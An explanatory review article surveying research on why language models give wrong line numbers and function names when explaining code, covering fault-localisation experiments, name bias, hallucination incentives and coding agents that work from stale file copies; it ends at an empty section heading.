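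The study used 1,500 C programs from a data structures course at Beihang University, each a single file, averaging 72 lines. It also used 432 projects from a compilers course, written in C++ or Java and averaging 20 files and 1,371 lines. The data included each student's last failing version and the version that finally passed. The lines that differed between the two counted as faulty.

FLAME gives a model the program, a description of the exercise, the outcome of a failing test and, for single-file programs, a similar program that passed. The model returns the program with a comment at the end of each line it considers faulty. Each comment starts with `// @@`, followed by an explanation. In one example, a program that checks whether a number is prime has a loop that runs while `i * i < n`. It accepts 9 as prime because the loop stops before trying 3, and the comment on that line gives `<=`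 as the fix.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each marked every program twice, giving six sets of marks per program. Each set was worth one vote, split equally among the lines marked. FLAME added up the votes and ranked the lines. A result counted as correct at "top-1" if the student had changed the line with the most votes.

#### Matching a marked line to the original

A marked copy of a program doesn't always have the same line numbers as the original. The model may insert a blank line, change the indentation or add a comment. For long projects, the researchers also allowed it to replace unimportant code with three dots, because the full text might exceed the output limit.

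FLAME therefore removes the added comments and compares the text of the lines. It converts each line into a list of numbers based on its characters or words, and treats two lines as a match if their similarity is above 0.9, where identical lines score 1. The search starts at the same line number in the original and works up and down until it finds a match.

Suppose a model returned orders.py with an extra blank line at the top and a mark on `total += order["price"]`. The marked statement would be on line 10 of the copy, but line 10 of the original is the return statement. Because the two don't match, the search would move outwards and find the right statement on line 9.

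The search stops at the first match, so it could still pick the wrong line in a program with several identical lines. If the model had left out a long stretch of code, the nearest copy of `return 0;` might not be the one the model had marked.

#### Results for marks and numbers

For comparison, Liu, Wang and colleagues ran a variant of FLAME that prompted the model for line numbers directly. The table shows the share of programs with at least one faulty line among the top 1, 3, 5 or 10 in the ranking.

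| Programs | Form of answer | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single files | Marked lines | 62.7% | 79.7% | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| | Line numbers | 15.8% | 30.2% | 39.3% | 51.9% |
| Projects | Marked lines | 42.4% | 60.0% | 66.0% | 67.6% |
| | Line numbers | 8.3% | 24.1% | 32.6% | 42.6% |

FLAME's top-ranked line was faulty in 941 of the single files with marking and in 237 with numbering. Removing any other part of FLAME, such as the failing test or the voting, lowered the count much less.

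Miscounting plausibly explains much of this difference, but it can't explain all of it. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that asking for line numbers often worked poorly "even when line numbers are explicitly prepended to each line", although a model can then copy the number instead of counting. They do not report scores for those experiments or say whether the programs in the main comparison had numbered lines. Marking may also help because the model has to reproduce each line before deciding whether to comment on it.

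Voting may also have widened the gap. If six answers each miscount a statement's position differently, their votes fall on six different lines, whereas votes add up when all six mark the statement itself. The paper gives no scores for a single model answering with line numbers, which would show how much voting matters.

Marking lines does not help a model identify the faulty line. In one failure, a student had forgotten to update the variable `ans`. FLAME explained this correctly but marked the line that printed `ans`. The fault was a missing line, so there was no faulty statement to mark, and a student reading the explanation could probably still have fixed the program. One of the researchers checked a sample of explanations for programs in which FLAME had ranked a faulty line in its top five, and judged 59 of 65 correct for single files and 52 of 55 for projects.

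### A baseline that scored 52.8 per cent

Asking for line numbers may be less damaging than the 15.8 per cent suggests, because another method that asks for them did not do badly. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared FLAME with a pair of prompts from an earlier study, which they group with methods that predict line numbers. Run on GPT-4.1, the prompts had a top-1 score of 52.8 per cent on the single files. FLAME's marking method scored between 38.0 and 52.7 per cent when it used just one of its three models, so the prompts did at least as well as FLAME did with any single model.

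In *Large Language Models in Fault Localisation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) first gave the model the code and asked for up to five suspicious places, the most suspicious first, each with a line number, the code on that line and a reason. In a follow-up prompt, they supplied a failing test and its error message and asked for a revised list. It is unclear whether the code in the prompt had line numbers.

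Because the prompt asked for the code on the line, the 52.8 per cent may not measure how often the line numbers were right. Wu and colleagues write that they took the first five "code statements" in each reply as its result, which suggests that they scored the quoted code. If so, an answer with the right statement and the wrong line number would count as correct. Liu, Wang and colleagues do not say whether they scored the code or the line number when they reran the prompts.

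If the score was based on the quoted code, the baseline belongs with the marking methods, because it too lets the model identify a line by copying it. The result would fit the view that numbers are the problem. If the score was based on the number, GPT-4.1 gave a correct one for about half the programs, and something other than the use of numbers must account for much of the variant's poor score. Quoting the code is very unlikely to have helped GPT-4.1 choose the number, because the prompt lists the number before the code and a model writes in order.

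The baseline also used a different model and did not receive the exercise description or the similar program. On the compiler projects it scored 28.9 per cent, while FLAME's models individually scored 33.6 to 38.9 per cent, so marking may have more of an advantage in long programs. A fair test would give one model the same programs with and without printed line numbers, and ask for a line number in some runs and a quoted line in others.

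Longer code makes a fault harder to find as well as harder to number. On real faults in Java projects, Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 beat the best conventional method, SmartFL, by 46.9 per cent at top-1 when it was given only the faulty function and the error log. When it was given the whole class, with its many functions, it did 49.9 per cent worse than SmartFL. If answers were scored by the statements the model quoted rather than by its line numbers, miscounting cannot explain this drop.

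Some earlier work used training to address the problem. Conventional methods run a program's tests and score each line by which tests reach it. *Impact of Large Language Models of Code on Fault Localization* (2024) instead proposed fine-tuning language models, which means training them further on examples of the task. LLMAO, another fine-tuned system from 2024, was one of FLAME's other baselines. Even after training on the previous year's submissions for the same course, it scored 15.5 per cent at top-1 on the single files, and most of the compiler projects were too long for it to process.

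### Numbering the lines in the input

Software can also print a number beside every line before the model sees the code, so that the model can copy line numbers instead of counting lines. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, May 2025) tested this on reviews of proposed changes at a large video company. The test used Llama 3.1 405B and 45 past changes to C++ code, each of which had introduced a fault that cost the company money.

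The model received the code with no line numbers, with a separate list of positions, or with a number at the start of each line (the "inline" form). The inline form also kept the plus and minus signs of a diff. In the shipping example, the new return statement would appear as `+47 return total + shipping`, so the model would not have to calculate the line number.

The researchers measured the share of the 45 faults that the comments identified. They counted every comment about anything else as a false alarm, even if it was valid, which is partly why the false alarm rates are so high. A combined score, calculated like F1, is higher when a model finds more faults and raises fewer false alarms. They calculated the false alarm rate and combined score twice, first for all changes and then counting false alarms only from the changes where the model found the fault.

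| Line numbers | Faults found | False alarms, all changes | Combined score, all changes | False alarms, fault found | Combined score, fault found | Valid lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All comments** | | | | | | |
| None | 30.4% | 95.7% | 7.6 | 93.1% | 11.2 | 90.5% |
| Separate list | 43.0% | 94.6% | 9.6 | 92.8% | 12.3 | 92.7% |
| Inline | 37.0% | 94.4% | 9.8 | 90.7% | 14.8 | 91.1% |
| **After merging three reviews** | | | | | | |
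| None | 17.8% | 90.7% | 12.2 | 72.7% | 21.5 | not given |
| Separate list | 17.8% | 93.5% | 9.5 | 76.0% | 20.4 | not given |
| Inline | 31.1% | 87.8% | 17.5 | 68.0% | 31.6 | not given |

The paper's table only partly supports its summary, which says that inline numbers gave the best performance and the best line success rate. Among all comments, the separate list found more faults and had the highest rate of valid lines. Inline numbers did best on false alarms and on both combined scores.

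Inline numbers had a clearer lead in the lower half of the table, where the system reviewed each change three times, merged the reviews and dropped points that only one review had raised. There, the separate list did worse than no numbers on every measure except faults found, where the two were equal. With inline numbers, the system found 14 faults (31.1 per cent), compared with 8 (17.8 per cent) for each of the other two methods. With only 45 changes tested, a difference of six faults is encouraging but not conclusive.

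None of these columns shows how often a comment pointed to the right line. According to the caption, the line success rate measures whether the model gave valid lines "regardless of correctness", so "defined at line 7" in explanation A would count as a success because orders.py has a line 7. An appendix defines the rate as requiring the correct line, but the caption's definition fits the results better. The model scored 90.5 per cent without any line numbers to copy, and the functions affected by these changes had about 95 lines on average, so even a poor guess would usually give a line that existed.

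The experiment therefore gives some evidence that inline numbers improve a review, perhaps because they make it easier to tie each comment to a piece of code. It did not measure their effect on the accuracy of line references.

All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Even in September 2026, Ait Hou and colleagues tested older models such as Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The error rates may be much too high for the models programmers use now. Newer tools have also changed the task by giving the model line numbers with the code. When Claude Code's Read command returns orders.py, the number 5 is already beside the function. If the model still gives the wrong number, it has copied a neighbouring one, ignored the printed one or relied on one that was right before somebody edited the file.

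## Why models give wrong function and variable names

A model sometimes writes the wrong name for a function even when it could copy the right one from the file. It learned many other names in training, and some of them fit the same sentence just as well, so it can write one of those instead.

### How a model writes a name

*On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025) gives `getUserDetails` as an example of a name that tokenisers tend to split. The characters around a name can also change how it is split. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) show a tokeniser splitting `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`, although adding a space after the dot keeps "factorial" whole. When a model translated the program without the space, it named its own factorial function `comb` and later referred to it as `combin`. It translated the program correctly when the space was added.

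Such changes usually do little harm on average. Li and colleagues tested nine models on programs with altered spacing or naming style, and no alteration moved average accuracy by more than 2.9 percentage points. However, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and these changes offset each other in the averages. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate of the nine, switched between a right and a wrong answer on 6.09 per cent of the programs that an alteration affected.

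Some tokenisers split names roughly where a programmer would. The rules in *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) divide `snake_case` into `snake` and `_case`, and would divide `compute_total` into `compute` and `_total`. Suppose a model with such a tokeniser is explaining orders.py and is about to write the function's name. Copying from line 5 favours `compute`, but training favours `calculate` if programmers use that word more often in names like this.

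A model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. To take some made-up numbers, suppose copying adds 4 to the score of `compute`, while training adds 1 to `compute` and 3 to `calculate`. The totals are 5 and 3, and if no other token is a serious candidate:

P(`compute`) = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³) ≈ 0.88

If copying adds only 1, the totals are 2 and 3, and the probability of `compute` falls to about 0.27, so software that always picks the most likely token would write `calculate`. Even when copying is strong, software that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities would write `calculate` about one time in eight.

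After writing `calculate`, a model is likely to add `_total`, because that token is common in such names and appears in the file. The wrong name then becomes part of the context, so the model can copy it in the next sentence.

### Attention heads that copy

Researchers have traced some of this copying to particular attention heads. Olsson and colleagues discovered induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, these heads emerge in training at the same point as a sharp improvement in models' use of context. In orders.py, once the model has written `compute`, an induction head could find the same token on line 5 and make `_total`, which follows it there, more likely. It can't correct a name that the model has already started with `calculate`.

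Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that fetch a detail from a long text. They inserted a sentence into unrelated text saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, then asked models about it. They scored each head by the share of the inserted sentence's tokens that it attended to most strongly while the model was writing those same tokens. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5 families, only 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1.

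The researchers then switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total, and every model's score on the test fell below 50. Switching off random heads lowered scores much less. With some of the copying heads off, a model's answer mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them off, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a reasonable suggestion for San Francisco but was not in the text. Even with every head working, a model sometimes copied from the wrong passage.

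Wrong names can resemble these answers. `calculate_total` is like the partial copy, a wholly invented name is like the bridge, and a neighbouring function's name is like the text from the wrong passage. But the test used ordinary prose rather than code, and *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that heads identified by copying in one domain don't carry over well to others.

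*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) offers a more specific explanation of how a model could keep a name's meaning but lose its wording. The researchers studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They found that some attention heads copy one token at a time and others copy the meaning of a whole word, with little overlap. When they disabled the token-copying heads in Llama 2, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and give synonyms. Disabling the meaning-copying heads made it worse at translation and synonyms but didn't affect exact copying. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

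With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama 2 paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat, for instance changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form. Since "compute" and "calculate" mean nearly the same thing, a model that relied on meaning could easily swap them. The experiment did not show a model doing this to an identifier, though, and Llama 3 kept the variable names `foo` and `bar` when it rewrote the loop.

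### Context against memory

Researchers measure how much models rely on their training by giving them statements that contradict well-known facts. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told 31 models that a country had the wrong capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. On average, the models gave the memorised answer 30 per cent of the time. Larger models relied on memory more. Most models also relied on it more for countries that people write about often, though Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not. Rephrasing the question, for example to begin with "Of course", changed the share of answers a model gave from memory by up to 95 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the single false statement with a fluent passage that elaborated on it, all 31 models followed the context more.

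In the simplest case, newer models almost always follow the context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer in the false sentence 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 per cent. When the models had already given their own answer before seeing the false sentence, the rate dropped to 85.1 per cent for Claude and 84.0 per cent for GPT-5.5, and all five models tested were less likely to follow the false sentence if the question was about a popular subject.

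These questions tested general knowledge, so the results are only a rough guide to how models handle identifiers. They suggest that a current model with orders.py in its context should nearly always copy `compute_total` correctly, because no well-known fact conflicts with that name. Errors seem more likely if the model guessed a name before the user pasted the file, or if the project has its own version of a function from a popular library.

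Inside the model, the balance between the supplied text and memory seems to shift as the made-up scores suggest. *ReDeEP* (2024) found that when models hallucinated, their copying heads made poorer use of the supplied text, while the layers that store knowledge from training contributed more. Some heads can favour either source, however. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that half of the heads that most strongly favoured the context in one kind of conflict favoured memory in another.

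### Four kinds of wrong name

The competition between copying and training explains some wrong names better than others. There are four kinds of wrong name, and they mislead readers in different ways.

| Failure | False statement about orders.py | Is the name in the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | "`calculate_total` adds up the prices" | No |
| Borrowed name | "The loop runs `orders.length` times" | No; `length` is how JavaScript gives the size of a list |
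| Invented name | "`load_orders` supplies the list" | No |
| Real name, wrong thing | "`total` counts the active orders" | Yes |

A nearly correct name is close enough to the real one for a reader to guess which function it refers to. Searching orders.py for "total", for example, would find `compute_total`.

A borrowed name is convincing because it is real somewhere else. The clearest published example is `int16`, which Llama3-70B presented as a Java data type. The model was summarizing a method, also named `int16`, that creates a `ColumnInt16` object, adds it to a list of columns and returns the object that is building the row. The summary described "a new column of data type int16 (16-bit integer)", but Java's 16-bit type is `short`. Maharaj and colleagues warn that a novice could conclude that Java has an `int16` type. Several Llama and Granite models missed the error when asked to check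 the summary.

The example is not clear-cut, however. The word `int16` was in the code, so the model may have copied it and taken only its meaning from other languages. A generous reader could also take the summary to describe the column's format, which would make it roughly correct.

*Beyond Functional Correctness* describes models mixing up Matplotlib and Plotly, two Python libraries for drawing charts, when they generate code. Of the 1,212 hallucinated snippets examined, only 0.25 per cent mixed libraries within one program, while 16.9 per cent had undefined variables. A further 26.0 per cent involved false knowledge of a library or project, which can include names borrowed from elsewhere.

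A model may also invent a name for something that such code would usually contain. Granite-20B described a database lookup in `getJobID`, although the method only returns −1. A method that fetched job IDs would need a source for them, such as a database. In a code review, another model invented `orderPathKey`, which was also a plausible name for something that wasn't there.

When a model attaches a real name to the wrong thing, looking up the name doesn't reveal the mistake. Maharaj and colleagues found that models often confused the calling function with the one it called, especially when several functions shared a name or a function called itself. One Java method in their collection, `writeShort`, does little except calculate an array position and pass it to another method, also named `writeShort`. An explanation that says "`writeShort` stores the value" could be right about one method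 and wrong about the other.

### Name bias

The summary of `getJobID` also shows name bias, since the model described what a method with that name would normally do. Name bias often overlaps with missing knowledge. If a line calls a function whose definition isn't in the context, the model has little besides the name from which to infer what the function does. Almost all of Maharaj and colleagues' annotators found such cases ambiguous too.

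Researchers can measure name bias by changing the names in a program without changing what it does. Here is `compute_total` with names that might come from a hospital's software:

```
def average_age(patients):
    count = 0
    for patient in patients:
        if patient["active"]:
            count += patient["price"]
    return count * (1 + TAX)
```

This function still returns 48 for the same three orders. A model that relied on the names might describe it as calculating the average age of some patients, although the code adds up prices and never divides.

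Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 600 code snippets in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. They replaced the names either with placeholders such as `func0` and `var0` or with names from an unrelated snippet. Each model then chose between a description of the actual code and a description of the snippet that had supplied the misleading names, so guessing would be right half the time.

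| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did almost as well with placeholders as with the original names, so they could identify the right description without helpful names. With misleading names, the same models chose wrongly 21 to 27 per cent of the time. The misleading names therefore led them away from the right description, even though the rest of the code was enough to identify it.

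When the models wrote their own summaries, misleading names had less effect. The summaries became more like the description of the unrelated snippet but stayed closer to the correct one. Renaming a function lowered the summary scores more than renaming a parameter or local variable, even though the function's name appeared only about once per snippet. Shen and colleagues also tried warning the models about altered names and telling them to replace the names with placeholders before answering, but this only partly closed the gap.

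Names had much less influence when nearby code determined the answer. In a separate test, models had to give the type (such as a list or a whole number) of each of 317 variables. Renaming the variables changed accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

#### Removing names from larger programs

Names matter more in longer code, because they often convey its purpose. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked four models to summarise programming contest solutions and Python classes, which group related functions, both with the original names and with the names obscured. GPT-4o scored the summaries out of 100 against reference descriptions.

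| Model | Classes, original | Classes, obscured | Contest code, original | Contest code, obscured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One class implemented the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game from the original code, but without the names it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. A summary with a low score may therefore have been accurate but didn't say what the code was for. Results for contest code changed much less, probably because it has few informative names to lose. Its variable names had a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in the classes.

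The researchers also had models predict what programs would output, which in principle doesn't depend on names. On 37 complex classes, DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell from 90.0 to 69.3 per cent when the new names were strings of nearly identical characters, but only to 88.8 per cent when they were misleading. Telling similar names apart may therefore be a separate difficulty from being misled by what a name suggests.

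Familiar names can also lead a model to repeat a memorised answer. When given contest programs with new inputs, Llama 4 Maverick repeated the old published output for nine programs when they kept their original names, five when they had look-alike names, and three when they had misleading names.

Other tests suggest that the size of the effect depends on the task and on what else the model is given. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), random names reduced models' recall in recognising algorithms by only 4 to 5 percentage points, and precision improved. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) reports that random names lowered a fine-tuned 7B model's summary score by 15.2 per cent, but by only 0.3 per cent when the model was also given a graph of the code's structure.

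A model can also keep a wrong name even when it understands the code. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), a small case study, found that Claude Opus 4.6 corrected misleading names in readable code but often kept them when reconstructing scrambled code, even beside comments that described the behaviour correctly.

### Why models should still use names

Good names are legitimate evidence about code, and programmers rely on them too. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped people find faults faster, and other work in which misleading cues gave programmers a false first impression. They don't recommend that models ignore names. They used misleading names as a stress test, so their results don't show how often name bias causes errors in ordinary projects, where names usually have some connection to what the code does.

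*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared how well small models and 50 computer science students predicted the output of the same renamed functions. The results below are for the students, grouped by programming experience, and the two most accurate models.

| Who predicted the output | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
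| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Intermediate students | 45.1% | 43.1% | 37.5% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Both models resembled the intermediate students, who coped with uninformative names but did worse with misleading ones. The most experienced students did better with misleading names, perhaps because they stopped relying on names and traced the code. There were only 50 students, split into three groups, so that improvement could easily be due to chance.

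Sometimes a name is the only evidence in the file. Nothing in orders.py shows what makes an order "active", so anyone explaining the file has to go by the word or look elsewhere in the project. By contrast, the whole body of `getJobID` was there to read. An accurate summary could have said that the name suggests a lookup but the method always returns −1.

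## Explaining code the model has not read or no longer sees

Suppose a programmer asks a model which function in a shop's software adds the tax, without showing it orders.py. The model might reply, "calculate_total in billing/orders.py, at around line 12." It has nothing to copy these details from, so the name, path and line number all come from what it learned in training about similar software. People who explain code normally name the function they mean, so a model that has learned to write like them will tend to give a name whether or not it has seen the real one.

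A model can correctly explain code it cannot see if the project is famous, because its training data may have included the code and tutorials and discussions about it. To find out how much of an answer comes from memory, researchers have to compare the model's answers with and without access to the code.

### Code-QA-Bench

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Code-QA-Bench*, a set of 628 questions about ten well-known Python projects, including the web framework Django and the testing tool pytest. The code alone is enough to answer 528 of them, and the other 100 also need the documentation. One question is what pytest does when several clean-up steps fail after a test. According to the reference answer, pytest still runs all the steps, starting with the most recent, and then wraps the errors in a single group.

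Claude Opus 4.6 prepared the 528 code questions by exploring a project, writing an answer based on what it found, and then writing a question to fit that answer. The reference answers for the other 100 questions came from the documentation alone.

Four models answered every question under three conditions:

- *No repository*: the model had only the question.
- *Code only*: the model could explore a copy of the project without its comments, documentation files or the descriptions that programmers write inside functions. The names of functions and variables were still there.
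- *Code and documentation*: the model could explore the complete project.

When a model had a copy, it could list folders, search the code and read files for up to 60 turns. GPT-5.4 then compared each answer with the reference answer and gave it 0 to 5 points each for accuracy, completeness and specificity. A specific answer names particular files, functions, classes or patterns in the code. The overall score is the total divided by 15. These are the averages for the 528 code questions:

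| Model | No repository | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 |
| Mean | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |

Access to the code raised the mean score from 0.50 to 0.86. Documentation added almost nothing, which is what the researchers intended, because they had removed anything from the reference answers that a reader couldn't work out from the code. On the 100 documentation questions, the mean was 0.63 with no repository, 0.86 with the code and 0.93 with the documentation as well. (The gain of 0.23 in the paper's abstract refers to these 100 questions.)

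Without the repository, the models did better on the documentation questions than on the code questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models find details such as function signatures harder to recall than what a library is for and how people use it. Among the code questions, those asking where something is had the lowest average score without the repository (0.479) and those asking why had the highest (0.536), a small difference.

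The paper gives separate scores for accuracy and specificity only for the documentation questions.

| Model | Accuracy, no repository | Specificity, no repository | Accuracy, code only | Specificity, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.05 | 4.05 | 4.15 | 4.97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.43 | 3.54 | 4.22 | 4.97 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.02 | 3.82 | 4.33 | 4.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.28 | 3.55 | 4.13 | 4.82 |

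Without the repository, Claude was the most specific of the four models, but Gemini was the most accurate. All four were vaguer than when they could see the code. On average, specificity fell by 1.16 points and accuracy by 1.26, but the models still averaged 3.74 out of 5 for specificity.

The difference between a model's specificity and accuracy scores doesn't measure how much it invented. That difference averaged about 0.8 points without the code and about 0.7 with it, and Gemini's was larger with the code. An answer can also lose accuracy points for a conceptual error even if all its names are right.

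GPT-5.4 was the only judge, and the researchers did not compare its scores with human scores. It had the reference answer but not the repository, so it could not check whether a file existed if the reference answer didn't mention it. An invented path could therefore have earned points for specificity without losing any for accuracy.

The projects' fame also matters, because the models could recall many real names. They would probably be less accurate about a private project, but the study can't show whether they would also be less specific. Arafat's three models, at least, kept citing files and line ranges when they had no code.

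### Rewards for guessing

Models may guess because developers reward them for it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where they compare a model to a student taking an exam. The exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If the student has a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly, a guess is worth 0.2 points on average and a blank is worth nothing, so it always makes sense to guess. If a wrong answer cost a point, the same guess would be worth:

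0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

Guessing would then pay only if the chance of being right was above 50 per cent.

According to Kalai and colleagues, most tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model trained to do well on them learns to bluff. They note that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

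Code-QA-Bench can also reward bluffing. An answer that named many files but got everything wrong could score 5 points out of 15, or 0.33. A model that answered that it could not see the repository would presumably score close to 0.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that models would make errors even without this incentive. Their proof concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They imagine a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half false, and use the probability the model gives each statement to sort them. If there are far more possible false statements than valid ones, and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, then approximately:

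share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly

A model that sorted 30 per cent of the statements wrongly would therefore write something false at least roughly 60 per cent of the time. This holds even if everything in the training text is true. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard to sort. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

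Function names are somewhat arbitrary, like birthdays. The programmer who wrote `compute_total` could just as easily have called it `calculate_total` or `order_sum`, and a private project's code may not be in the training text. But programmers follow naming conventions, so a guessed name is more likely to be right, or nearly right, than a guessed birthday.

Other researchers emphasize different causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this argument alongside a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. If the proof is right, better marking could make hallucinations rarer but not eliminate them. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would make no errors if it always answered "I don't know". Xu and colleagues would presumably count that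 answer as a hallucination, because they define hallucination as a mismatch between the model's output and the correct one.

After pretraining, developers often adjust a model toward answers that people or other models rate more highly, which may also encourage it to invent details. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that these raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a plausible invention can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training has reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

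### Instructions and tests that demand references

OpenAI's instructions for Codex require a start line whenever the model refers to a file. If the model has only a summary of the file, it has to open the file again, break the instruction or guess.

In *SWE-QA-Pro*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) required explicit file paths and line numbers when they graded answers to 260 questions about 26 lesser-known projects. They tested each model both with and without access to the projects. If the requirement applied in both cases, models without access could meet it only by remembering or guessing.

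Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 13 points higher when it could explore the projects. Part of that gap arises because the researchers dropped questions that models could answer well without the code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three models they used to decide. Even so, their method produces questions that are harder to answer well from memory than questions about Django or pytest.

Lyu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to favour answers that cite particular files and symbols. Another model scored its answers against a reference answer. To discourage fluent but incorrect answers, the researchers made correctness worth 30 per cent of the reward and clarity only 10 per cent. Kalai and colleagues' argument suggests also penalising a false reference more heavily than a missing one, because otherwise a model that can't find the right line may still score higher by inventing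 one.

### How coding agents lose the source

A coding agent's copy of a file can become outdated after the agent edits the file. Suppose an agent reads orders.py, sees that `compute_total` starts on line 5, and then adds two lines below the tax rate to exempt children's clothes. The function now starts on line 7, but the old listing in the agent's context still shows it on line 5.

| Line | When the agent read the file | After the edit |
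|---|---|---|
| 1 | `TAX = 0.2` | `TAX = 0.2` |
| 2 | blank | new line |
| 3 | `# Work out what customers owe` | new line |
| 4 | blank | blank |
| 5 | `def compute_total(orders):` | `# Work out what customers owe` |
| 6 | `total = 0` | blank |
| 7 | `for order in orders:` | `def compute_total(orders):` |

If the agent now repeats "defined at line 5", it has copied the number correctly from an outdated listing. The "line 7" in explanation A is now right, by coincidence. The agent can reread the file, or it can work out the new position from its own edit with the same sort of arithmetic as a diff. But a programmer might also save a change in an editor, run a tool that reformats the code, or switch to another version of the project. The agent's context may contain no sign of such a change, and then the agent can't do the arithmetic. If the programmer renamed the function, the agent's name for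 it would be out of date too.

Long sessions cause another problem, because a context can hold only so much text. When space runs short, some agents replace the earlier part of the session with a summary. For orders.py, the summary might be "adds up the active orders and applies tax". That is enough to explain the function correctly but not to name it or say where it starts. If the programmer then asks for the name, the model doesn't have it, much as before it read the file, but the summary gives it enough information to make a very plausible guess. The summary could also contain a mistake. If it gave the name as `calculate_total`, the model could keep repeating that name because the original code would no longer be in its context to contradict it.

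An agent may also have only part of the file. A search for "price" in orders.py might return line 9 and one line on either side. The model would see the addition and the multiplication by `1 + TAX`, but not the function's name on line 5. Claude Code's Read and Grep commands can return less than the agent needs.

Access to a whole project therefore doesn't guarantee a well-supported answer. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RepoProbe*, using questions that developers had asked in GitHub discussions. The projects dated from 2024 or later, which made it less likely that models had memorised them. The researchers found that answers tended to be more clear than correct. They also describe an "edit bias", in which a model proposes changes to the code before understanding how the project works. In one example, the model rewrote the source code when the developer only needed to change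 a setting.

Neither these tests nor Code-QA-Bench measures how often agents cite code that has since changed. In all of them, models answer questions about a project without editing it, so files don't change after a model reads them. Researchers could measure the problem by editing a file halfway through a session and then asking for a function's name and line number. Comparing agents that reread the file with agents that didn't would show how many errors came from the outdated copy. A similar test could replace the file in the agent's context with a summary.

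### Security reports about functions that did not exist

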